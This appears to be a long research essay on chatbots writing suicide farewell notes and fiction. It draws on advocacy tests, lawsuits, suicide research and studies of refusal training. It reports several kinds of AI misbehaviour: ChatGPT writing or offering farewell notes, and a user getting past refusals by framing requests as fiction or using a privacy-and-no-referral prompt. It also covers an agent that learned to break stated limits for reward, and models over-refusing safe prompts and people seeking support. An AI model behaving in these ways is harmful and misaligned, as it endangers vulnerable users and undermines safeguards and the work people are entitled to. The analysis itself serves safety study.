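The centre also sent each of its 60 prompts to the API 20 times. Researchers read all 1,200 responses, with a second person checking the labels and a third helping to settle disagreements, and judged 638 (53%) harmful. This headline figure covers eating disorders and drugs as well as suicide. None of the 60 prompts asked for a farewell letter, so the figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT writes them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), a summary for the public, may give that impression because it mentions the notes shortly before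 the figure. Three of the 20 prompts about suicide and self-harm did ask for creative writing, either a poem or social media posts about self-harm.

The 53% is also less precise than you would expect from 1,200 responses. Through the API, 24 of the 60 prompts produced no harmful responses in 20 attempts each. The other 36 produced all 638 harmful responses, which made up 89% of their 720 replies. Whether GPT-4o gave a harmful answer therefore depended mostly on the prompt and only a little on chance. If the prompts are a sample of what a troubled teenager might ask, the effective sample size is close to 60, and the standard error is about six percentage points instead of 1.4.

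More of the same 60 prompts led to a harmful answer in the app, where 45 did, than through the API. This is surprising, because each prompt was sent 20 times through the API. Even a prompt that draws a harmful answer 5% of the time has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). The centre suggested that hidden settings in the app might make ChatGPT more compliant. A simpler explanation is that in the app the prompts were part of a long conversation, and the researchers had simple ways of getting past a refusal. In either case, testing isolated prompts through the API would have made ChatGPT look safer than it was for the depressed girl. Transluce compared apps with APIs in 2026 and found that models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from the banners with crisis resources.

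ChatGPT ended 297 of its 638 harmful responses with a suggestion for what to do next, and some of these encouraged the user to go further into the harmful topic. Such suggestions matter for indirect requests because a user who wanted one letter might accept an offer of a second. In an Associated Press report published by PBS, a researcher asked for a more extreme follow-up to a post about self-harm, and ChatGPT immediately wrote a poem.

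In October 2025 the centre compared GPT-4o with GPT-5. Futurism reported that GPT-5 did worse, giving harmful answers in 63 of 120 responses. GPT-4o refused to write a fictional farewell note to a user's parents, while GPT-5 agreed and offered to do it safely and creatively. This is compatible with Transluce's finding that recent models are much safer than GPT-4o, because a newer model can be far less likely to encourage suicide and still be more likely to write fiction about it. Transluce's results suggest that this was also true of models released after GPT-5.

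GPT-4o's refusal is also odd because it had written three farewell notes for the centre a few months earlier. The context may explain the difference, since the notes came late in a long conversation and the refusal answered a prepared prompt. OpenAI may also have changed the model or its safeguards in between. A single response, whether a note or a refusal, is weak evidence of how often a model will write such notes.

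The centre published a further report, *Safety Not Found*, in November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children were harmful, and that the share doubled to 82% when the researchers used simple techniques to get round the safeguards. ChatGPT again wrote a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old. OpenAI had promised to notify parents when a child seemed to be in crisis, but the centre found that it almost never did.

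The drop from 53% to 41% is weak evidence that ChatGPT became safer. Neither figure is a rate for farewell letters, and if the centre used a new list of about 60 prompts, the choice of prompts alone could easily explain the 12-point difference. The letter is more informative because it shows that a ChatGPT model of late 2026 could still be prompted to write a farewell letter despite signs that the user was a child. This fits Transluce's finding that a few such cases remain.

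The centre is an advocacy group and went looking for failures, so its tests are better at showing what can happen than how often it does. McBain told the Associated Press, in a story carried by TribLive, that he doubted the trickery behind some of the most shocking responses was likely in most real conversations. He was more concerned with how chatbots answer people who show signs of suicidal thinking. His doubt is a fair criticism of the 82%, but it applies less to farewell letters, because a person can ask for one without saying what it is for.

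## What the help may do to the person who asks

Researchers can't ethically test for harm by giving a finished farewell letter to half of a group of suicidal people and comparing them with the other half. The evidence comes instead from related research on warning signs, therapeutic writing and media coverage of suicide, and from a few deaths after which families read the chats. It gives more reason for concern about suicide notes than about fiction, and there is very little evidence about role-play.

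### Farewell notes

A chatbot could do harm most directly by saving the person time. It finishes a goodbye letter in seconds, while someone who writes one alone has to picture each reader and find words for them, and may put it off or have second thoughts.

Delay can matter a great deal because an acute crisis is often short. In *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients after a suicide attempt, and 47.6% said they had first thought about that attempt ten minutes or less before making it.

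The same finding limits the argument, because people who act within ten minutes have little time for letters, and most people who die by suicide leave no note. If the time it takes to write a letter protects anyone, it probably protects people whose plans develop over days or weeks, and nobody knows how many of them would have stopped at the letter.

A finished note could also change how the person thinks about dying. In their primer, Saltz and Leibowicz summarise a theory that the desire for suicide can arise when people feel both that they are a burden and that they don't belong. A polished letter written to spare the family pain might strengthen the feeling of being a burden by making the death seem kinder than it would be. A letter that reminds the writer of the people who would miss them might weaken both feelings. The theory allows for either effect, so developers can't use it to predict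 which one to expect.

Clinicians treat preparation as a serious sign. Saltz and Leibowicz call past behaviour, particularly earlier attempts and self-harm, the strongest predictor of suicide, and add that most AI systems have no access to this history. But Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*, pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that no broad category of risk factor predicted much better than chance.

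The primer also quotes Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre. He estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Suppose, as a made-up example, that writing a farewell note tripled this risk to about ten in a hundred. The note would then be a warning well worth acting on, even though about 90 of every 100 people who wrote one would still be alive two years later.

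A post on the website Speaking of Suicide (2025) is by someone who once wrote a suicide note to their parents. The writer lived, and the parents never had reason to read the note.

A note may also predict an attempt without causing it. The intention to die may lead someone to do both, in which case the note itself adds no danger. Helping with the letter could still do harm, because the request may be the clearest warning a chatbot gets, and a model that simply writes the letter misses the chance to ask what is going on. This seems to me a stronger objection than the one about saving time, since it holds even if the finished letter has no effect.

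The argument that this help may benefit the person who asks starts with research on writing about painful experiences. *Experimental Disclosure and Its Moderators* (Frattaroli, 2006) combined 146 randomised studies in which people disclosed their thoughts and feelings, usually in writing. The average effect on health and wellbeing was positive but small, a correlation of 0.075. This is roughly equivalent to 54 in 100 people doing better than average after disclosing, compared with 46 in 100 who did not disclose. Few of the studies concerned people with suicidal thoughts, so the result is at best indirect evidence about someone in crisis.

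The research applies even less to a letter that a chatbot writes. Participants in these experiments put their own experiences into words, typically for 15 or 20 minutes on several days. A user who receives a finished letter does almost none of that work, and the letter is about leaving rather than what happened to her. The research offers some support for a chatbot that asks questions and lets the user do the writing.

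A letter can also lead to help if someone reads it in time. A woman who starts a goodbye letter to her brother may end up telling him, for the first time, how bad things are, and he can ring her if she sends it that evening.

### Stories about suicide

There is much more research on how the media portray suicide, and most of it concerns news. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 31 studies and pooled the 20 with a lower risk of bias. Suicides rose by 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide (95% interval 8% to 18%). When reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%). One additional general report about suicide made no detectable difference.

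Some media coverage of suicide may protect people. In *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (2010), Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues compared 497 Austrian press reports with suicide rates after publication. Rates tended to fall after reports about people who had suicidal thoughts but did not act on them. This is a correlation from six months in one country, but it suggests that a story's effect on readers can depend on how it ends.

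The best-known evidence on fiction is harder to interpret. Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) studied US suicide rates around the March 2017 release of *13 Reasons Why*, a television series about a girl's suicide. Among people aged 10 to 17, the rate in April was 28.9% higher than expected from earlier trends. Romer (2020) reanalysed the data and found that the rise among boys was no greater in April than in March, which was almost over when the series came out. He found no clear effect on girls, although the main character is a girl.

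None of this research covers stories that people ask a chatbot to write for them. Such a story could be less influential than a newspaper report because it is private and invented, while the newspaper tells millions of readers about a real death, often of someone they admire. But the story's main character may share the user's job, family and troubles, and people may be more affected by a character they identify with. The user can also ask for the scene again with changes, which is closer to rehearsal than reading a newspaper is.

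Cause and effect are also harder to separate. Most people who read about a celebrity's suicide did not seek out the subject, but someone who asks for a story about her own death already has it in mind. If she later makes an attempt, the story may have contributed to it, or her request may only have been an early sign.

The news research is still a reasonable guide to which stories are most concerning. Stories that describe a method or present death as a solution resemble the riskier kind of coverage, while stories in which the character tells a friend and gets through the night resemble the kind that may protect readers. Transluce's rate for suicide fiction would therefore be more informative with a breakdown of how the stories end and how much detail they give.

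Clinicians' opinions are unlikely to settle how this help affects the person who asks. Stanford University (2026) described research in which experts disagreed about chatbot replies on mental health, largely because they had trained in different clinical frameworks. Kiana Jafari, who directs the Stanford Center for AI Safety, said that averaging the scores of experts who disagree doesn't produce the truth. Even if a panel agreed on a rule for suicide fiction, the panel could still be wrong about how it affects users.

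### Role-play and the chatbot as confidant

Therapists sometimes use role-play to help people practise difficult conversations. A chatbot could do the same by playing a user's mother while the user works out how to tell her about their suicidal thoughts. Role-play could also be harmful if the user rehearses suicide with a chatbot that accepts the decision to die. Studies of news and television are a poor guide to the effects of either kind of role-play, because viewers can't reply to what they watch.

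Like any intimate use of a chatbot, long role-play also raises the concern that the chatbot takes the place of a person who would have noticed the user's distress. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit and was suicidal as a young adult, told NPR that telling another human being how she really feels is an act of recovery. A friend can also visit a suicidal person or take them to a doctor.

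How much a person loses by confiding in a chatbot depends on what they would have done otherwise. The chatbot may be a dangerous substitute for a friend they would have told, but someone who would have told nobody may raise the subject only there, and that conversation could lead them to talk to a person. Both kinds of user presumably exist, and a transcript rarely shows which kind a user is. Refusing to write a particular letter or story wouldn't prevent this substitution, which happens over months of ordinary conversation.

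### Sophie Rottenberg

The best-documented death connected with a farewell note is Sophie Rottenberg's. She was a 29-year-old public health policy analyst who died by suicide in early February 2025. Her family found her ChatGPT history five months later and gave NPR nearly 1,800 pages of it, so much of what follows comes from that record rather than a legal claim.

In the autumn of 2024 Rottenberg used ChatGPT for recipes and cover letters. She also used a prompt that circulated online to make it act as a therapist called Harry. According to *Families and lawmakers grapple*, a report by the Buffalo, New York, television station WKBW, the prompt told the chatbot to keep things private and not to refer her elsewhere. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, it still recommended professional help, a safety plan and the 988 helpline.

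NPR reports that ChatGPT twice refused to write a suicide note for the journalist Laura Reiley's daughter, then wrote it the third time she asked. Reiley gave a slightly different account in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025), writing that her daughter had asked the chatbot to improve the note. The difference matters for the argument about delay, because someone who asks for edits has already done the hard work of drafting the note. Either way, Reiley thought the result didn't sound like her daughter.

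Rottenberg's request was explicit, and she had told the chatbot months earlier that she was planning to kill herself. The chatbot recognised the danger and refused twice before complying, so this was not a case of a model missing a hidden meaning. Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, said the chatbot was responding to Rottenberg's request and not necessarily to her state of mind.

In *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*, Chatterjee (2026) reports that Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused her daughter's death. Reiley claims that without it, more of her daughter's distress would have spilled over into relationships with real people, and her daughter might be alive today.

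The evidence is mixed on whether the chatbot contributed to Rottenberg's secrecy. She told it that she had not been truthful with her therapist and didn't plan to tell anyone about her suicidal thoughts, so she was certainly confiding in it. But the instruction to keep things private suggests that she already wanted to hide them. She also didn't hide them completely. Reiley wrote in The New York Times that Rottenberg told her parents in December that she was suicidal, but presented the crisis as something that would pass. Her parents were supporting her, and she had a therapist and doctors.

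OpenAI told NPR that the situation was heartbreaking and that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses with advice from mental health experts. Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued. The public knows about his chats mainly from court filings, in which each side selects the passages that help it.

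O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) summarised the complaint for the Associated Press in *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old*. The complaint alleges that Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and that over thousands of interactions it became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. It also alleges that ChatGPT offered to write the first draft of a suicide note and gave him detailed information about a method.

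Rottenberg's case included no such offer. If the allegation is true, the model itself proposed the preparation, rather than only failing to refuse a request. The family also alleges that Raine got past some refusals by saying his questions were for fiction, and that ChatGPT had given him the idea. This is the only part of either case that closely resembles an indirect request, although he allegedly wanted information, not a story.

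OpenAI answered in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but saying that a full reading of the chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said Raine had told ChatGPT about significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, from several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said in the filing that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people around him and felt ignored. His reported messages don't establish how anyone responded to him.

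The hundred referrals help both sides. They show that ChatGPT did not simply encourage him, though a reader of the complaint might assume it did. They also suggest that it repeatedly detected signs of danger and kept the conversation going, which makes it hard to argue that nobody could have seen the risk.

### Where the litigation stands

The Raine case is now part of a larger proceeding. On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT harmed users' mental health and pushed some to suicide, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination lets one court handle the evidence and legal questions the cases share. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the cases arise from GPT-4o, a much older model than the recent ones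 in Transluce's study.

In August the court was still organising the plaintiffs' side of the cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee.

In October 2026 Tech Justice Law filed three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers another suit, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Axios reports that Google also faces litigation over suicides and that Florida has sued OpenAI.

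Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. They filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The complaints allege a range of violations, many of which resemble earlier claims against Meta, so counting them as eight more suicide cases would be a mistake.

The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of strict product liability and negligence. Under strict liability, the family does not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but California law still requires it to show that a defect was a substantial factor in causing the harm. A jury could reach that conclusion without finding that Raine would otherwise have lived a long life. A verdict either way would therefore be weak evidence about how farewell notes or fiction affect users in general.

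### Why a case can't show what would have happened otherwise

To know whether a chatbot caused a death, one would need to see the same person's life without it. Researchers get round this by comparing groups. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 people in crisis would die without a chatbot's help with a note, and 12 in 1,000 with it (both numbers are invented). If p<sub>0</sub> is the risk without the help and p<sub>1</sub> the risk with it, the share of deaths in excess of the normal rate is:

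(p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) / p<sub>1</sub> = (12 − 10) / 12 ≈ 17%

No one could tell from the 12 chat logs which two deaths were the extra ones. Each log would contain a farewell note written by a chatbot and would look damning.

The number of deaths due to the help could also be higher than two. The conversations might have saved two of the ten people who would otherwise have died and caused the deaths of four others. The total would still be 12, but the help would have caused a third of the deaths. A comparison of groups shows only the net effect, so a chatbot could be harming some users and helping others while the overall rate barely changes.

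Even if chatbots had no effect on suicide, many people who died by suicide would have used one. More than half of surveyed US adults say they have used a chatbot, according to NPR, and about 48,000 people in the country died by suicide in 2021. If chatbot users died by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, about 24,000 people a year would do so after having used a chatbot at some point. Far fewer would have discussed suicide with it, but some would have.

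Help can look dangerous because people already in danger seek it out. An older National Academy of Sciences report, cited in MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026), estimated that about half of suicides were among patients already receiving mental health treatment. This does not show that treatment causes half of all suicides. The same caution applies to chatbots, although a therapist who wrote a patient's farewell note would still have to answer for writing it.

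The cases that become public are also a skewed sample. A family may search a laptop after a death, but if someone asks for a farewell letter and then changes their mind, no death prompts a reporter or lawyer to look. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know what happened to both groups. OpenAI has the conversations but usually can't tell who later died, and health authorities' death records don't include the conversations.

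## What refusal training teaches a model and what it leaves out

Developers don't know which replies harm people, so they train their models on human or automated judgements of what to refuse. Those judgements are easiest to make when a request states its purpose. If most of the harmful examples in training are explicit, a model can learn to refuse requests based on their wording and still write a farewell letter for a suicidal user who never mentions dying.

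This explanation for Transluce's results is plausible but unproven. Transluce measured how models behaved but did not test which parts of their training caused that behavior. The evidence on causes comes from experiments on other models, most of them small and open.

### How refusal training works

A developer starts by collecting both harmful and harmless prompts, because a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse everything. *AprielGuard* (2025), a technical report on a safety filter, describes WildJailbreak, an open collection of more than 262,000 prompts with replies. Some of its harmful prompts are direct and others are disguised, and it includes harmless prompts that resemble both kinds.

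In supervised learning, the developer pairs each harmful prompt with a refusal and each harmless prompt with a helpful answer, then adjusts the model to make those replies more likely. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as:

L = α Σ ℓ(x<sub>h</sub>, y<sub>r</sub>) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(x<sub>b</sub>, y<sub>a</sub>)

Here x<sub>h</sub> is a harmful prompt and y<sub>r</sub> is the refusal paired with it, while x<sub>b</sub> is a harmless prompt and y<sub>a</sub> is its answer. The loss ℓ is large when the model gives the target reply a low probability. The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set how much refusals count relative to helpful answers.

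This formula doesn't depend on why a reply is right. If every harmful prompt contains an alarming phrase and no harmless prompt does, a model that reacts only to those phrases can reach as low a loss as one that identifies the danger itself.

In reward training, the model writes its own replies, people or an automated judge rank or score them, and the update makes the better ones more likely. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an example in which a small model wrote eight replies to each harmful prompt from WildJailbreak. The researchers dropped prompts whose replies were all safe or all unsafe, because the method compares replies within each group and the model would learn nothing from eight equal scores. This left 13,700 samples for the model's reasoning mode and 6,700 for its ordinary mode.

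An indirect request could easily drop out of such a training set. Suppose the model writes eight versions of a goodbye letter, and the judge sees only the request and each reply. The judge will probably rate all eight as safe, and the developer will discard the prompt, even if the user had said earlier that she saw no future for herself.

### A toy example

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that two of the most widely used sets of harmful prompts for testing model safety rely too heavily on overtly alarming phrases such as "commit suicide." The leading developers' training data may be more varied than these test sets. But a developer who uses such tests to decide when a model is safe enough won't notice if the model ignores context.

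A small invented model shows how this can happen. Let E be 1 if a request has explicit wording and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 if there are signs of risk in the context. The probability of refusal is:

P(refuse) = σ(6E + 0.5C − 3), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

The weight on wording is 12 times the weight on context. The table shows what the model does with these weights and what it would do if further training raised the weight on C from 0.5 to 5.2.

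| Request | E | C | Refused, weight on C = 0.5 | Refused, weight on C = 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, no signs of risk | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Same letter, signs of risk | 0 | 1 | 8% | 90% |
| Explicit request alone | 1 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| Explicit request, signs of risk | 1 | 1 | 97% | over 99% |

With the original weights, the signs of risk raise the chance that the model refuses the letter by only three percentage points.

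More training on explicit requests would barely help. In this kind of model, each example changes the weight on C in proportion to (y − p) × C, where y is 1 if the model should refuse and p is its current probability of refusing. A prompt without context has C = 0, so it doesn't change the weight. An explicit request with signs of risk has C = 1, but the model already refuses it 97% of the time, so the error, y − p, is only 0.03. The letter with signs of risk, which is the kind of case a set of explicit prompts lacks, has an error of 0.92 and moves the weight about 30 times as far.

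The developer could add pairs of training examples in which only the context, C, varies. The same letter request would appear once after an ordinary conversation and once after signs of risk. If the developer added only the requests that follow signs of risk, the model could learn to refuse all letter requests, because the word "letter" would predict refusal as well as the context does.

Xue and colleagues' experiments support the case for matched examples, although they were trying to fix the opposite error, refusing harmless requests. They took harmful training prompts and removed the harmful part. Before refusal training, a version of Llama 3 refused fewer than 4% of the harmless remainders. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. Adding about 22,000 general harmless examples left the model refusing 96% of the problems in a mathematics test. That figure fell to 1% with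 248 harmless examples matched to the harmful prompts. However, the model trained on matched examples complied with 8% of the harmful prompts in one test, up from 1%.

This work might barely improve the developer's test score in the toy example. Suppose that 98 of 100 harmful test prompts are explicit requests and two are risky letters. Raising the weight on C to 5.2 would increase the refusal rate for the letters from 8% to 90%, but the overall score would rise by less than two points.

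The toy model treats context as either on or off, whereas a real model has to combine evidence over many turns. Refusal is also a poor stand-in for a good reply to someone in distress, and developers now train models to use alternatives such as safe completion.

### How much real models weigh context

The benchmark in *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes close to measuring the weight on C directly. It tests 18 models on requests paired with a description of the user, since the same question or purchase could be harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, for example. It has 1,507 pairings that the researchers judged harmful and 429 in which they replaced the risky profile with an ordinary one.

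On average, the models refused 18.6% of the harmful pairings and 18.4% of the harmless ones, so the profile made almost no difference. GPT-4o distinguished them better, refusing 31.9% of the harmful pairings and 20.0% of the harmless ones. On the toy model's scale, that gap corresponds to a weight on C of about 0.6, close to the invented 0.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest safety score. It refused 63.8% of the harmful pairings and 30.5% of the harmless ones, which gives a weight of about 1.4.

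These models are old, and three of the 18 were safety classifiers, not chatbots. Some of the labels are also debatable. The benchmark counts helping a person with depression buy the ingredients for a margarita as a failure, but many people would call a refusal patronising. Still, the models were given the relevant facts, and most hardly used them.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

A model that judges requests by their wording is also likely to refuse people it ought to help. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as questions about how to kill time at an airport. It also included 200 unsafe prompts, most of them small edits of the safe ones, to catch models that would answer anything. The researchers labelled the replies themselves.

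With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%, so a model's instructions can matter as much as its training. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. The safe prompts included 25 requests for definitions, such as "What is suicide?", and Llama 2 fully refused 40% of them.

Röttger and colleagues blamed the refusals on "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models reacted too strongly to particular words. This doesn't explain every refusal, because when asked about violence in a video game, Llama 2 usually recognised that it was a game and refused anyway.

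Those models are now outdated, but the stock phrases that developers teach are still a plausible cause of the problem. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, changing only how the safety replies were structured. When the replies began with a standard refusal and then gave a reason, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of the safe XSTest prompts. It answered 71% when the replies gave only a reason, and 80% when the reason named what was wrong with the particular request. Removing the refusal phrase left compliance with harmful prompts at 2% on one test and raised it from 2% to 6% on another.

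A refusal phrase is the same whatever the request, so the model can learn to produce it in response to a crude cue. Explaining why a request is dangerous is harder to do without representing the danger. Kim and Kim did not test indirect requests, but reasons would probably help there too, since a reason for not writing the letter would have to mention what the user said earlier.

Developers still use XSTest. For example, the report on *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model, uses it as its measure of overrefusal. But every XSTest prompt is a single question with no earlier conversation. A developer can use it to teach a model that "kill" is harmless in "kill time", but this won't make the model better at telling an ordinary letter from a suicide note.

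### How deep the training goes

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) examined how refusal training changes a model's output, token by token. (A token is a word or part of a word.) They tested early versions of Llama and Gemma on 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2's chat version began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

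Qi and colleagues then added a refusal phrase to the start of replies from the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training. The most effective phrase cut the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model could already continue a refusal because the ordinary text it was trained on contained enough examples, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by changing the first few words.

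Refusal training appears to have mainly changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens of a harmful answer. Researchers compared the base and chat models' predictions for each token of such an answer using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions match. The divergence was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

Supervised learning and reward training both give a model little practice at stopping a harmful response partway through. People who write example refusals don't begin with harmful help and then refuse, so supervised learning has no examples of stopping halfway. In reward training, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely writes a harmful beginning, so it rarely gets a penalty that would teach it to recover.

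This suggests that whether a model refuses an indirect request is determined very early. If a request for a letter doesn't prompt a refusal at the start, this kind of training does little to make the model refuse later, as the letter becomes more clearly a goodbye.

More recent work shows that the effect can extend well beyond the opening of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with standard training on preferred and rejected replies. The staged method suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly overall. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 under standard training. But the experiment concerned replies already labelled unsafe, so the method would help with farewell letters only if someone had labelled such letters as unsafe in context.

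### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model can fail to refuse because it doesn't recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm and helps anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal.

As a model reads a prompt, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. Zhao and colleagues compared these numbers at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting markers. They looked at harmful requests that the model mistakenly accepted, because these show whether the numbers track harm or the model's behaviour. The numbers for these requests resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for other requests that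 the model was about to accept.

The researchers used the differences between groups of requests to find a "harmfulness direction" and a "refusal direction", patterns they could add to the model's internal numbers. In Zhao and colleagues' slides, the similarity between the two directions in Llama 2 is only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

To test what the directions do, Zhao and colleagues gave the model a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, and asked whether it could cause harm. The model normally answered no. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at no. The change to yes is the stronger evidence, since a push towards refusing would not produce it. The refusal direction makes words like "no" more likely whether or not the model represents the request as harmful,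 so the unchanged answer is harder to interpret.

They also report that harmfulness directions vary between types of risk, while refusal directions are more uniform. If so, a model that learns to recognise harmful requests about weapons won't necessarily recognise a request from a suicidal user, even though it would refuse both kinds of request in the same way.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study of what training adds, compared 18 base models of 1 to 27 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. It measured how easily a simple classifier could detect harmfulness from the models' internal activity and, separately, how strongly each layer pushed the output towards refusal. Post-training strengthened the push towards refusal in all 18 pairs but did not systematically make harmfulness easier to detect. The median share of that push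 in the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%.

This evidence suggests that refusal training mostly teaches a model to refuse requests it already recognises as dangerous. If so, it would work well for explicit requests, which a model can recognise as dangerous from pretraining alone, but do little for requests whose danger the model doesn't recognise. However, the study used harmful and harmless prompts and did not compare the same request in two different conversations. A model might learn to read context from other parts of its training, including general practice at following long conversations.

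Models can also refuse people who disclose suicidal thoughts without asking for anything harmful. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) derived a refusal direction from general harmful and harmless prompts, excluding suicide and self-harm, and tested whether it predicted which suicidal posts a model would refuse to engage with. For the two models that refused most, its predictions scored between 0.73 and 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Refusal behavior learned on other topics had apparently spread to people looking for support.

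### Training to finish the task

Developers train a model to refuse some requests, but they also reward it for completing what users ask, such as writing a letter. A grader who sees only the request may count it as a failure when a reply asks the user how she is doing.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) studied this conflict in AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. An agent could complete each task within stated limits but could score higher by breaking those limits, for example by making more calls to an outside service than it had permission for. The agent was told the limits but was rewarded only for the work. In one experiment, a quarter of the training tasks contained such a conflict. After 128 training updates, the agent broke the limits and scored higher by doing so in 97.9% of attempts on one type of task.

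Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty λ from the reward whenever the agent broke a limit. If λ exceeds the extra reward from breaking a limit, the best strategy in principle is to obey. On 32 unfamiliar tasks, the share of attempts that the agent completed without breaking a limit rose from 53.1% to 89.1%, and it still did all the work.

The same arithmetic suggests why a penalty might not work for farewell letters. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a finished letter and 0.6 for a reply that asks about the user instead. The grader deducts 1 point if the letter is for someone at risk, but notices the risk only with probability q. A letter for someone at risk then scores 1 − q on average, so the model does better by asking only if q is above 40%. Shen's software detected every violation automatically, but a grader who sees only a polite request for a letter might miss the risk almost every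 time.

Shen's results show that this pressure can be strong, but a small agent scheduling computing jobs is very different from a chatbot talking to a suicidal person, so the results don't show how strong it is in ChatGPT or Claude. Axios describes a similar tension in chatbots in its report on Mpathic's benchmark. It gives the example of a user who wants help planning an extreme diet, and asks whether models can stop being agreeable when a user's goal is dangerous.

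### Other explanations for Transluce's results

If models rely on wording, they should refuse requests that contain alarming words and accept those that don't. Transluce's results fit this poorly in one respect. Recent models readily wrote stories about suicide, even though requests for them usually mention it. They seldom helped with farewell letters, which a user can request without mentioning death. Part of the difference may come from how often the simulated users asked for each, but a model that simply reacted to the word "suicide" would not be so willing to write the stories.

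The developers may have chosen to permit such fiction. Transluce classes it as a grey area, and a company that had received complaints about overcautious models would have good reason to allow it. A deliberate policy would explain why the remaining problems include many pieces of fiction but few farewell notes. It would also fit the Center for Countering Digital Hate's finding that GPT-5 agreed to write a fictional farewell note that GPT-4o had refused to write.

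This is a hypothesis, because Transluce's results don't show what any developer intended, and it explains only part of the pattern. A developer could allow fiction in general but not stories that appear to be about the user, and a model could make that distinction only if it detected the resemblance.

Models may also miss the risk altogether, which is Schwettmann's explanation. Other research supports it. Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al. (2026) found that all the models they tested handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly. *MENTOR* (2025), a paper on risks that depend on context, argues that conventional safeguards focus on explicit intent and the form of a request, which would make such failures likely.

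But a failure to detect risk can't easily explain the mixed replies that Axios described. A model that urges a user to seek support before writing the story has presumably detected some sign of risk. It could be automatically adding a helpline number whenever a request mentions suicide, but that wouldn't explain why it expresses concern when a user simply asks for a letter.

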